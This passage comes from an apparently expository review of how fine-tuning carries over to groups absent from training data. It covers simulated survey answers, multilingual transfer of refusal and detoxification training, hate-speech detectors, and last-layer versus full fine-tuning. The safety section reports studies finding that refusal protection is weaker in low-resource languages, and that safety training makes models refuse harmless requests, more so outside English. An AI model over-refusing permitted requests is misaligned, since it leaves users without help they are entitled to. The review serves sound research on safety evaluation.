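where $F(k)$ is the share of people who chose one of the first $k$ answers and $G(k)$ is the model's prediction of that share. Suppose that 10, 40, 30 and 20% of a group chose the four answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a model predicts 30, 40, 20 and 10%. The running totals are 10, 50 and 80% for the people and 30, 70 and 90% for the model. They differ by 20, 20 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.5 divided by 3, or about 0.17.

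Total variation distance would be the same for a shift from "very likely" to "somewhat likely" as for a shift from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Wasserstein distance counts the second shift three times as much. Suh and colleagues' formula omits the division by $K-1$, but their reported distances seem to include it, since predicting equal shares for every answer gives an average distance of only 0.178.

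Even a perfect model would not reach zero, because a poll samples a limited number of people. To estimate this floor, the team repeatedly drew new samples from the real respondents and measured how far each sample's answers were from the original ones. Relative improvement is the share of the avoidable error that fine-tuning removes:

$$\frac{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{floor}}}$$

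For people aged 18 to 29, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reduced the distance from 0.185 to 0.096, and the floor was 0.023. The relative improvement was therefore 54.9%, which is the 0.089 reduction divided by the 0.162 gap between the original distance and the floor.

### Groups that the training prompts never named

The team tested this model on 23 groups whose names were missing from the training prompts. Some of the results were:

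| Unseen group | Floor | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 55.5% |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 54.9% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44.0% |
| Midwest | 0.016 | 0.153 | 0.095 | 42.5% |
| Roman Catholic | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 37.1% |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 29.8% |
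| "Other" race | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 27.5% |

Relative improvement averaged 43.1% for the unseen groups and 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data. The remaining distances were also almost equal, at 0.108 for unseen groups and 0.106 for seen ones. Because the two sets contain different groups, this comparison does not measure how much a group's absence from the training data affects predictions for that group.

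The results were weakest for people who chose "other" as their race and for Orthodox Christians. People in the first group have very varied backgrounds, and Suh and colleagues suspect that their opinions are hard to infer from those of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The label "other" also gives a model little information about them. Orthodox Christians are a small group, and predictions improved less for small religious groups even when the training data named them. For Hindus and Muslims, for example, the published distances imply relative improvements of about 38%. Absence from the prompts may therefore explain only part of the low figure for Orthodox Christians.

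However, only the age labels were new to the fine-tuned model, because the people in the unseen age groups also belonged to groups it was trained on. In one of Pew's polls, 98.9% of respondents counted as male or female, and both were training groups. Pew also polls a standing panel, so many of the same individuals probably answered both the training and the test questions.

This overlap suggests one way a model could predict a new group's answers. Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats support a policy, and that the model has learned in pretraining that 55% of people over 65 are Republicans and 45% are Democrats. A weighted average gives 42% support among people over 65. The estimate would be wrong if older Republicans thought differently from younger ones, and the training data would not reveal that difference. Suh and colleagues do not establish how their models generalise.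 A stricter experiment would remove everyone over 65 from the polls before calculating the answers of any other group.

### Does the model follow the group in the prompt?

A model could get closer to every group's answers without telling the groups apart. Fine-tuning might simply teach it how Americans in general answer polls. Suh and colleagues checked for this as follows:

1. They took the real answers of one target group, such as people with a postgraduate degree.
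2. They asked the model the same questions while naming each education level in turn.
3. They measured how far each set of predictions was from the target group's real answers.
4. They compared the pattern of distances with the real disagreements between the groups.

If the model follows the prompt, its predictions should be closest to the target group's real answers when the prompt names that group, and less close as the named education level becomes less similar. Real answers from the different education levels show this pattern. The fine-tuned model's predictions also showed it, although its training prompts had named only two of the six levels. The original model's predictions did not. The pattern also appeared for age, where all four groups were unseen in training, and for party and ideology. For race, the fine-tuned model again failed to predict the answers of the "other" group.

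This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the group's name. But Suh and colleagues compare the patterns by eye, so the test does not show how much of the improvement depends on the name. An experiment with countries gives a better idea of how much.

### Countries missing from fine-tuning

Splitting the data by country also avoids the overlap between groups, because Kenyan respondents don't appear in the figures for Germany. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics. They trained the models on 150 questions and 46 countries, then tested them on eight African countries and 11 countries with medium GDP, none of which were in the training data.

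As a control, they also replaced the country in each test prompt with another one at random. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct and measure similarity to the real answers, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
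| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

In the first row, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.231, and 0.176 of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models that Cao and colleagues tested, this share ranged from 57 to 88%. The fine-tuned models had already learned how people in 46 other countries answered the same questions, so even a rough average of those answers would have been a good first estimate.

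Naming the right country still helped, and it helped more after fine-tuning. In the first row, it raised the score by 0.055 in the fine-tuned model and by 0.024 in the original. The control may slightly understate this benefit, since a random country will sometimes be similar to the right one.

Answers to new questions were much harder to predict than answers from new countries. On new questions, the model did no worse for countries missing from fine-tuning than for countries included in it. The comparison is imperfect because the countries differ, but it gives no sign that leaving a country out did much harm. One reason may be that the model made limited use of differences between countries. Cao and colleagues found that predictions, with or without fine-tuning, varied less from country to country than people's answers did.

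If the difficulty is placing a new country among known ones, training a model on the differences between groups should help. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) tried this in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They first fine-tuned a model on the answers in the usual way. Then they estimated how answers shift when one background attribute changes, pooled that estimate over many pairs of groups, and trained the model to reproduce the shift. For example, if support for a policy were five points lower among rural people than city people in most age groups, the model would learn to predict a similar gap in an age group with few respondents.

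This method lowered the Wasserstein distance on the unseen African countries in Cao and colleagues' test from 0.073 to 0.064 for Llama 3 8B, and from 0.076 to 0.067 and 0.067 to 0.062 for two Qwen 3 models. These gains are modest, and the method relies on attributes having separate effects. It could lead to wrong predictions if, say, living in the countryside made young people more conservative but had no effect on old people.

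### Losing the variety of opinion

A model's predictions can be close to a group's typical answer without showing how much the group's members disagree. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured this by dividing the standard deviation of a model's predictions by that of people's real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

Ziaei's models received a short description of each respondent and predicted that person's answer. The most accurate, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the World Values Survey, got 57.9% of answers right. The spread of its predictions was 50% of the spread in people's actual answers overall, 70 to 87% in five Western countries, and only 11% in Nigeria. On whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on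 the ten-point scale.

Absence from the fine-tuning data can't explain the result for Nigeria, because Ziaei drew training examples from all 12 countries and held out only the questions. Much of the loss of variation came before the survey fine-tuning. The original pretrained model had a ratio of 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than people's, but general training to follow instructions lowered the ratio to 0.59. A further stage of that training raised it to 0.64. Fine-tuning on the survey then lowered it to 0.50, but improved accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55.

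A model that makes a single best guess for each person will inevitably lose some of the spread in answers. If 70% of people who fit a description choose the same answer, that answer is the best guess for all of them. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser given the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it lost differences that the descriptions could have helped to predict.

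SubPOP's training avoids part of this problem because it uses each group's whole distribution of answers. When Suh and colleagues trained a model on only each group's most common answer, its average distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 without fine-tuning. Training on the whole distribution reduced it to 0.106. Ziaei's results are therefore a stronger objection to fine-tuning on individual answers than to SubPOP.

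A model's predictions can also erase differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary model that predicts the same distribution of answers for three groups, yet exactly matches the population as a whole. A second imaginary model produces differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong groups. The paper therefore scores a model separately on its accuracy for each group, on the amount of difference between groups, and on structure, meaning whether the same pairs of groups are relatively close or far apart as in the real survey.

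Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of eliciting answers, the median accuracy was about 0.83 but the median structure score was only about 0.06. Fine-tuning six models on Mexico's answers to the World Values Survey raised the score for how closely the average prediction matched the average real answer within Mexico by 0.038, but lowered the combined score for the three measures by 0.010. The training data contained only answers for Mexico as a whole and no information about how Mexicans differ from one another. SubPOP does have separate answers for different groups, and calculating the structure score for its unseen groups would be a more exact test than comparing patterns by eye.

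### Information that a model holds but barely uses

A model may have information about groups even if it fails to distinguish them. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, separates three properties of group identity inside a language model. Group identity is readable if a probe can recover a group's opinions from the model's internal representations. It is faithful if groups with similar opinions lie close together in those representations. It is used if it affects the model's answers.

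Robbani studied Mistral 7B without survey fine-tuning, using 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much their real answers differed and how far apart the groups were inside the model. In the best locations, the rank correlation between these two measures reached about 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, after a correction for searching more than a thousand locations. It was only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

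Latent separation is therefore useful here if it reflects real disagreements. Yet it hardly affected the model's predictions. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their total error. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 actually differed by 11 points, but changing the age group in the prompt moved the prediction by only 1.7.

Robbani also copied the model's internal numbers from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another to see whether the answers would move towards the first group's. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and ideology, where the internal arrangement was among the least faithful. The evidence of an effect was only suggestive for groups defined by age and party, where the arrangement was among the most faithful. The comparison covers only six pairs of attributes, but it shows that a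 model does not necessarily use a faithful arrangement.

A probe on the model's internal activations came closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions. For groups defined by age and party, the probe's distance from the real answers was 0.211, compared with 0.300 for the model's predictions. But averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question gave a distance of 0.133. That average ignores which group is being predicted, so even a large improvement in distance can come from learning about the question alone. As in Cao and colleagues' control, a low average error is weak evidence that a model has placed a new group correctly.

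These results describe a model before survey fine-tuning, and they agree with Suh and colleagues' finding that their original model did not follow the group in the prompt. They also suggest why training on 22 groups could help with others. If a pretrained model already has a rough representation of many groups, fine-tuning may teach it to use that representation, even for groups that the training prompts never mention. No result here tests that explanation directly.

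### Does the improvement carry over to other surveys?

Robbani suggests a less favourable explanation, that fine-tuning may only teach a model the habits of one survey. In support, Robbani writes that fine-tuning in the style of SubPOP degrades on unseen surveys. Suh and colleagues' own results don't bear this out. They also tested their models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs and which was not in the training data:

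| Model | Pew questions, before | Pew questions, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Distances were slightly larger on the General Social Survey than on Pew's questions, both before and after fine-tuning. Allowing for the floors, fine-tuning removed 41 to 49% of the avoidable error on Pew's questions and 47 to 51% on the General Social Survey, so the improvement carried over in full, at least for the 22 groups in the training data. Suh and colleagues tested unseen groups only on Pew's questions.

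Cao and colleagues took models fine-tuned on the World Values Survey and tested them on questions from Pew's international polls, including for countries missing from the training data. Llama 3's similarity score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten countries in the training data and by nearly as much, from 0.613 to 0.755, for the medium-GDP countries missing from it.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) provide better support for Robbani's concern in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used models fine-tuned on SubPOP to predict individual answers, then compared the average prediction with the real average. On two newer Pew questions, the errors were 44.8% and 33.1%, about the same as the 47.5% and 31.2% from prompting a model with each person's demographic details. On a survey of what people had eaten, fine-tuning raised the error in estimated daily calories from 88%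 to 181%.

That survey asks for a free-text list of foods, which has little in common with choosing a lettered answer in an opinion poll. The two Pew questions are more similar, but there too the task was to predict individuals' answers from up to 25 personal details, while SubPOP trains a model to predict a whole group's answers from a single label.

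## Safety training in one language, tested in others

A request for help with a crime is harmful in any language, so developers want safety training, the fine-tuning that discourages a model from producing harmful text, to work equally well for everyone. Most of the data for it is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. Speakers of other languages are therefore the subgroup missing from the fine-tuning data, although the pretraining data usually includes their languages.

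### English training against toxic text

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on prompts paired with a preferred and a rejected continuation. DPO makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one. It compares the probabilities of both with those under the original model, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the original.

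All 24,576 of their training pairs were in English. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to elicit insults, threats and other toxic text, in 17 languages including English. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated them. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

| Model | Before | After English DPO |
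|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

One language out of 17 can account for at most six percentage points of any drop in the average, so most of the improvement came from languages missing from the fine-tuning data. But Li and colleagues didn't train models on those languages for comparison, so we don't know how much leaving them out hurt the results.

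Perspective API supports only languages with at least a moderate amount of text online, so the study left out the languages where transfer is most doubtful. Every score also depends on this one program, which may miss more insults in some languages than in others. The team didn't analyse whether English training reduces toxicity specific to another culture.

### Neurons shared between languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Each neuron in the layers they studied has two lists of numbers. One determines which inputs activate it, and the other determines which words it then makes more likely. Their analysis had five steps:

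1. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic English comments from the model's representations.
2. They picked the 100 neurons whose output pointed most nearly in the probe's toxic direction.
3. They kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.
4. They checked which words these neurons promote. One promotes "destroyed" along with the French "détruit" and parts of the Polish and Italian words for damage. For at least a dozen of the 36, the team found no toxic theme.
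5. They turned the 36 neurons down and let the model write again. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, although mGPT has 196,608 such neurons.

Before DPO, toxic prompts in many of the languages activated these neurons. After DPO, the neurons were less active in every language. English training could therefore reduce toxicity in Korean because both languages rely on some of the same neurons.

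These neurons may be only a small part of the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied four other models in English. In each model, they changed only the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity, setting them to their activations after DPO. This produced only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes spread over many neurons. The mGPT experiment therefore shows that the 36 neurons contribute to toxic text in many languages, but not that DPO works mainly through them, since turning neurons down by hand can change them more than DPO does. The smaller changes might also carry over between languages, but this study tested only English.

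### Predicting transfer from translations

If languages share the relevant parts of a model, transfer from English should work best for languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by bilingual sentence retrieval, using 200 prompts that exist in all the languages. For each Korean prompt, for example, they found the English prompt with the closest representation and counted how often it was the translation. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

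The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage drop in toxicity was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 for Llama 2. In mGPT, languages such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish had high accuracy and large drops, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest drops.

This independently supports the idea that transfer happens through shared representations, and it doesn't rely on total variation distance (TV). Retrieval and TV can disagree. Suppose one number in a representation encodes a sentence's meaning and another encodes its language. The TV between English and Korean would be 1, the maximum, yet every sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language would be its translation. Retrieval tests whether meanings match across languages, which may matter more for transfer than whether the two languages' representations overlap. It would also detect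 a mismatch like the one between purple 4s and green 2s, which a comparison of overall distributions would miss.

The amount of pretraining data is an alternative explanation, since the four languages with the smallest drops also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, found more support for this explanation. They ran English DPO on four newer models, and toxicity in other languages fell in all four. Similarity between translated sentences predicted the size of the drop only for Gemma 2 9B and its base version. For Aya Expanse, the relationship was reversed. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large web archive, was a moderately good predictor for every model except the Aya ones.

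Neplenbroek and colleagues did not replicate the original study exactly, because they used the average similarity between translations instead of retrieval accuracy. The two measures can differ, since a sentence can be very similar to its translation but even more similar to another sentence. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, is more consistent with the original result. It reports that transfer was especially effective between languages with similar representations.

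English training also made Llama 3.1 switch away from the prompt's language more often. This switching can't explain all of the drop in toxicity, because Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only text in the prompt's language, and the Aya models became less toxic without switching more often.

### Refusing harmful requests

Krasnodębska and colleagues did compare training with and without the test languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests and used DPO to teach them to refuse. The training data covered English only (2,889 examples), six widely spoken languages (17,334) or 12 European languages (34,668). The table gives the share of 1,400 harmful requests in each language that the 70-billion-parameter model answered harmfully, according to automatic judges:

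| Language | Before | English only | Six languages | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| German | 49.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Polish | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Latvian | 57.3% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Lithuanian | 50.4% | 8.2% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 11.1% | 1.5% |

The six languages include English and German but none of the last five in the table. Training on English alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but it left 13 times as many in Slovenian as training on all 12 languages did. The larger size of the 12-language training set can't easily explain this difference. The model trained on six languages had six times as much training data as the English model and half as much as the 12-language model, and it still gave harmful answers to 11.1% of Slovenian requests.

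The team also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. In seven of the 11 other languages, the model trained on English gave fewer harmful answers than the model trained on the test language itself. In Latvian, for instance, the English-trained model answered 6.2% of requests harmfully, compared with 8.1% for the Latvian-trained model. But the Latvian-trained model answered 35.0% of English requests harmfully. As with accents, a measure of distance that is the same in both directions can't explain this difference.

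After safety training in English, rates of unsafe replies were low, but the share of replies in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe, but a model that replies this way would be of little use to someone with a harmless question.

### Languages with less data

Those 12 languages are all European, and the gaps appear to be larger elsewhere. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to languages with little data. In one of the studies, by Deng and colleagues (2024), harmful content was about three times as likely in such languages as in widely used ones. The review attributes these failures to uneven pretraining, a shortage of preference data from native speakers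 and weak transfer of the model's internal representations of harm.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that literal translations of harmful prompts and versions adapted to the local culture had similar representations within a language, but both were only weakly connected to the representations that English safety training relies on. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the separation causes harmful answers.

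How much protection carries over also depends on the model and the test. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests in a multilingual set after safety training only in widely used languages. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 5.9% of requests in that set and 23.4% in another. Adding text in other languages to the training data made both models give fewer harmful answers.

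*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a much larger gap for a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In January 2026, the model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. These figures are weak evidence. Each language had only 14 prompts, so a measured rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 13 to 65%. The English prompts were also more direct than the others, and the scoring program searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer.

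The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards were only marginally stronger in English than in other languages in a joint government test of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Even in English, agents passed only about 40% of the tests, and for some models and risks they did worse in English than in other languages.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models before and after safety training in English and five other languages, including Thai and Arabic. In most cases outside English, the models lost more usefulness than in English, and in many of these cases they also gained less protection. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore not enough to show that safety training has transferred well.

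### Hate-speech detectors in 14 languages

Detectors of hate speech allow a fuller comparison between languages, because researchers have labelled posts in many of them. For *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one language at a time and tested each model on all 14, which gave 196 combinations. They then repeated the experiment with two Gemma models. They measured performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and other posts. Some of the results were:

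| Test language | Other training language | Llama 3, trained on test language | Llama 3, trained on other language | Gemma 3, trained on test language | Gemma 3, trained on other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Urdu | 85 | 85 | 75 | 82 |
| Bengali | Urdu | 79 | 79 | 70 | 76 |
| Malay | Indonesian | 78 | 78 | 71 | 75 |
| Persian | Arabic | 80 | 80 | 75 | 73 |
| French | English | 94 | 78 | 90 | 77 |
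| German | English | 90 | 69 | 94 | 69 |
| Spanish | Chinese | 90 | 42 | 88 | 41 |

Training on another language's posts thus sometimes worked as well as training on posts in the test language, or better. Quantity may partly explain this, since the Urdu training set had twice as many hateful posts as the Hindi one, and the Arabic set had more than four times as many as the Persian one. Bengali is better evidence because its training set was as large as the Urdu one. However, an appendix lists lower scores for Llama 3 when trained on the test language, 80 in Hindi and 70 in Bengali, so even the ties in the table are uncertain.

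Across the 182 pairs of different languages, the F1 score had a rank correlation of 0.46 with similarity in grammar and language family, 0.35 with overlap in the posts' collection dates, and −0.19 with the difference in dataset size. Linguistic similarity was therefore the best of the three predictors, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

The correlations also reflect factors other than transfer. A language whose posts are easy to classify will have high scores whatever the training language, and the datasets define hate differently. The same researchers compiled the English, French, German and Spanish posts, which could make transfer among those languages look better. The study didn't measure distances between the languages inside the models, so it doesn't directly test the latent separation hypothesis.

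Training on several related languages seemed to work much better than training on one. Training on English, French and Spanish gave a score of 93 on German, compared with 69 after training on English alone and 90 after training on German. In all 11 tests that left the test language out of a group, the score matched or beat the one from training on the test language. These results need replication before they count as strong evidence of transfer to unseen languages. In one group of four languages, every score was exactly the same whether or not the training data included the test language.

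Adding more languages to the training data sometimes lowered scores. Training on all 14 languages together lowered the score on Persian from 80 to 64 and on Malay from 78 to 62, even though both were in the training data. With equal numbers of posts from each language, the scores were still only 67 and 63.

The team also read some of the posts that the models had classified correctly or incorrectly. The detectors often recognised explicit slurs and threats even in languages unrelated to the one they were trained on. A detector trained on Persian, for instance, recognised a French post that combined a racial slur with a death wish. But a detector trained on Spanish missed a Chinese post that belittled women by referring to a Tang dynasty emperor. Training on Korean worked better for posts like this.

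## What pretraining covered and how much is retrained

English safety training probably carried over to other languages partly because the models had learned those languages in pretraining. A developer with no labelled data from a group can still choose which pretrained model to start from and how many of its weights to retrain. Both choices can change how well the model does on that group.

### Last layer or whole network

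Alloula and colleagues ran their allocation experiments both ways on the same data. The table shows how much the loss on a group falls, according to the fitted line, as the group's share of the fine-tuning set rises from 0 to 100%:

| Attribute | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: view | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| X-rays: portable or fixed machine | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| X-rays: lying down or upright | 0.008 | 0.009 |
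| X-rays: sex | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Skin images: source | 0.023 | 0.230 |
| Skin images: body site | 0.014 | 0.173 |
| Comments: sexual orientation | 0.026 | 0.243 |
| Comments: race | 0.022 | 0.146 |

Full fine-tuning made the slope of the loss about four times as steep for X-ray view and nine or ten times as steep for image source and sexual orientation. It made almost no difference to the slope for patient position (lying down or upright). Loss may exaggerate the contrast, because it rises quickly when a model is confident and wrong. For image source, the slope of balanced accuracy became about six times as steep.

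Training from scratch, without the first round, also gave slopes up to ten times as steep as last-layer fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had reached that level for skin images and comments, so the first round of training may have given little protection once all the weights could change. It is unclear whether "from scratch" means that the team started from random weights or from the ImageNet and BERT weights used in their other experiments.

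A fine-tuning method that loses more accuracy when a group is missing from the training set can still perform better on that group. Suppose last-layer fine-tuning gives 80% accuracy on women when the training set includes them and 79% when it doesn't, while full fine-tuning gives 90% and 85%. Full fine-tuning loses five points of accuracy instead of one, but a hospital with no women in its training set should still prefer it because it is more accurate on women.

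Greater separation between the groups doesn't explain the steeper slopes, because in the examples Alloula and colleagues show, full fine-tuning left the distance between groups close to what it was in the pretrained model, whatever the allocation. For X-ray views, their explanation is that a model needs different features for each view. This makes sense for a training set with both views, but is less convincing for one with only frontal images, where the model gains nothing by reading side views correctly.

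Fine-tuning could also change both groups' representations a lot without changing the distance between them, if it moved both the same way. A last layer that worked before the move might then fail.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes one way full fine-tuning could especially harm a group missing from the fine-tuning data.

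Suppose a model grades the amount of fluid in the chest from two measurements. The first, $x_1$, is visible in every X-ray, but the second, $x_2$, is visible only from the side, so it is zero in every frontal image. The correct grade is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network combines the measurements into one feature, $z = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the last layer multiplies $z$ by a weight $v$. Pretraining has set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to their ideal value of 1, but the last layer is new and starts at $v = 0$. The hospital has only frontal images for fine-tuning.

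If it retrains only the last layer, $v$ rises to 1. The model then predicts $x_1 + x_2$, which is correct for both views.

If it retrains all the weights, this happens instead:

1. The training signal for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is zero in every training image, $b_2$ stays at 1.
2. The training signals for $v$ and $b_1$ are not zero, so both weights grow until $vb_1 = 1$ and the grades for frontal images are correct.
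3. When the training steps are very small, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. The only positive solution to both equations is $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$.
4. The model now predicts $x_1 + 0.79x_2$. It is still perfect on frontal images, but it gives the sign visible from the side 21% too little weight.

The last layer has adjusted to a feature that changed for frontal images but not for side views. A bad starting value of $v$ makes the error much worse. If $v$ starts at −2, the same calculation gives the prediction $x_1 - 1.82x_2$, so more fluid visible from the side lowers the predicted grade.

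Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. They show that if the pretrained features are good enough and the last layer starts out wrong, some error remains on inputs unlike the training data, however long training lasts. To avoid this, they suggest training the last layer first and then all the weights. In the example, the second stage would start with $v = 1$ and no error on frontal images, so the weights would not change and the model would stay correct on side views.

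### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on deep networks. They fine-tuned pretrained image models on six datasets and tested them on ten others that differed from the training data in some way. These are the accuracies:

| Test data | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning | Last layer, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
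| Unfamiliar data, average | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Living-17, unseen kinds of animal | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30, unseen kinds of object | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |

Compared with training only the last layer, full fine-tuning was about two points better on familiar data and seven points worse on unfamiliar data. The seven-point average probably overstates the effect for unseen subgroups, because much of it comes from changes of style, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, paintings and clip art, where the difference was 24 points. In the last three rows, which are closest to the case of an unseen subgroup, full fine-tuning was 2.5 to 4.6 points worse. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the missing kinds or continents, so it doesn't measure how much leaving them out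 hurt performance.

Stopping training earlier didn't solve the problem. Even with the best stopping point chosen using the unfamiliar test data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for retraining only the last layer.

The advantage of training only the last layer also depended on the two conditions in the theory. With a weaker pretrained model on Living-17, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the unseen kinds and last-layer training scored 66%. On a test set collected in nearly the same way as the training data, full fine-tuning scored almost ten points higher than last-layer training.

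The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the representations of seen kinds by an average of 0.0188 and those of unseen kinds by 0.0167. Unseen kinds moved less, as predicted, but in the linear example the feature's weights wouldn't change at all for the part of the input missing from training. Training the last layer first reduced both movements by a factor of more than 15, which fits the theory better.

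Feature distortion may not explain the steep slopes in Alloula and colleagues' experiments either. Their first round of training had already produced a last layer for the same task, so the distortion should have been small if full fine-tuning started from that layer. The models may instead have forgotten part of what they had learned about the missing group, or learned signs that worked only for the group they were fine-tuned on.

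### Later results, including LoRA

Training the last layer before the rest of the model has also helped in other settings. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that it beats ordinary full fine-tuning on unfamiliar text and changes the representations less. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies institutions that train a shared model together and then adapt it to their own data. Adapted models lost more general performance when their features had changed more, and training the last layer first reduced both the change and the loss.

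LoRA changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but it can still sharply reduce accuracy on data unlike the fine-tuning set. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) trained detectors of AI-made images on the output of a single image generator. On varied images from other sources, one detector was 95.9% accurate with a new last layer and 63.5% accurate with LoRA. In speech recognition, however, LoRA usually improved performance on accents missing from training. One difference is that the speech models were trained on several accents at once, while the detector was trained on only one generator.

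Training only the last layer fails when the pretrained representation lacks the necessary information. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) reports that, in distinguishing 394 fonts, training a new last layer gave 36.6% accuracy, full fine-tuning 93.4% and LoRA 97.9%. The test used fonts the models were trained on, so it doesn't measure transfer, but a model that can't do the task for familiar groups won't work for an unseen one either.

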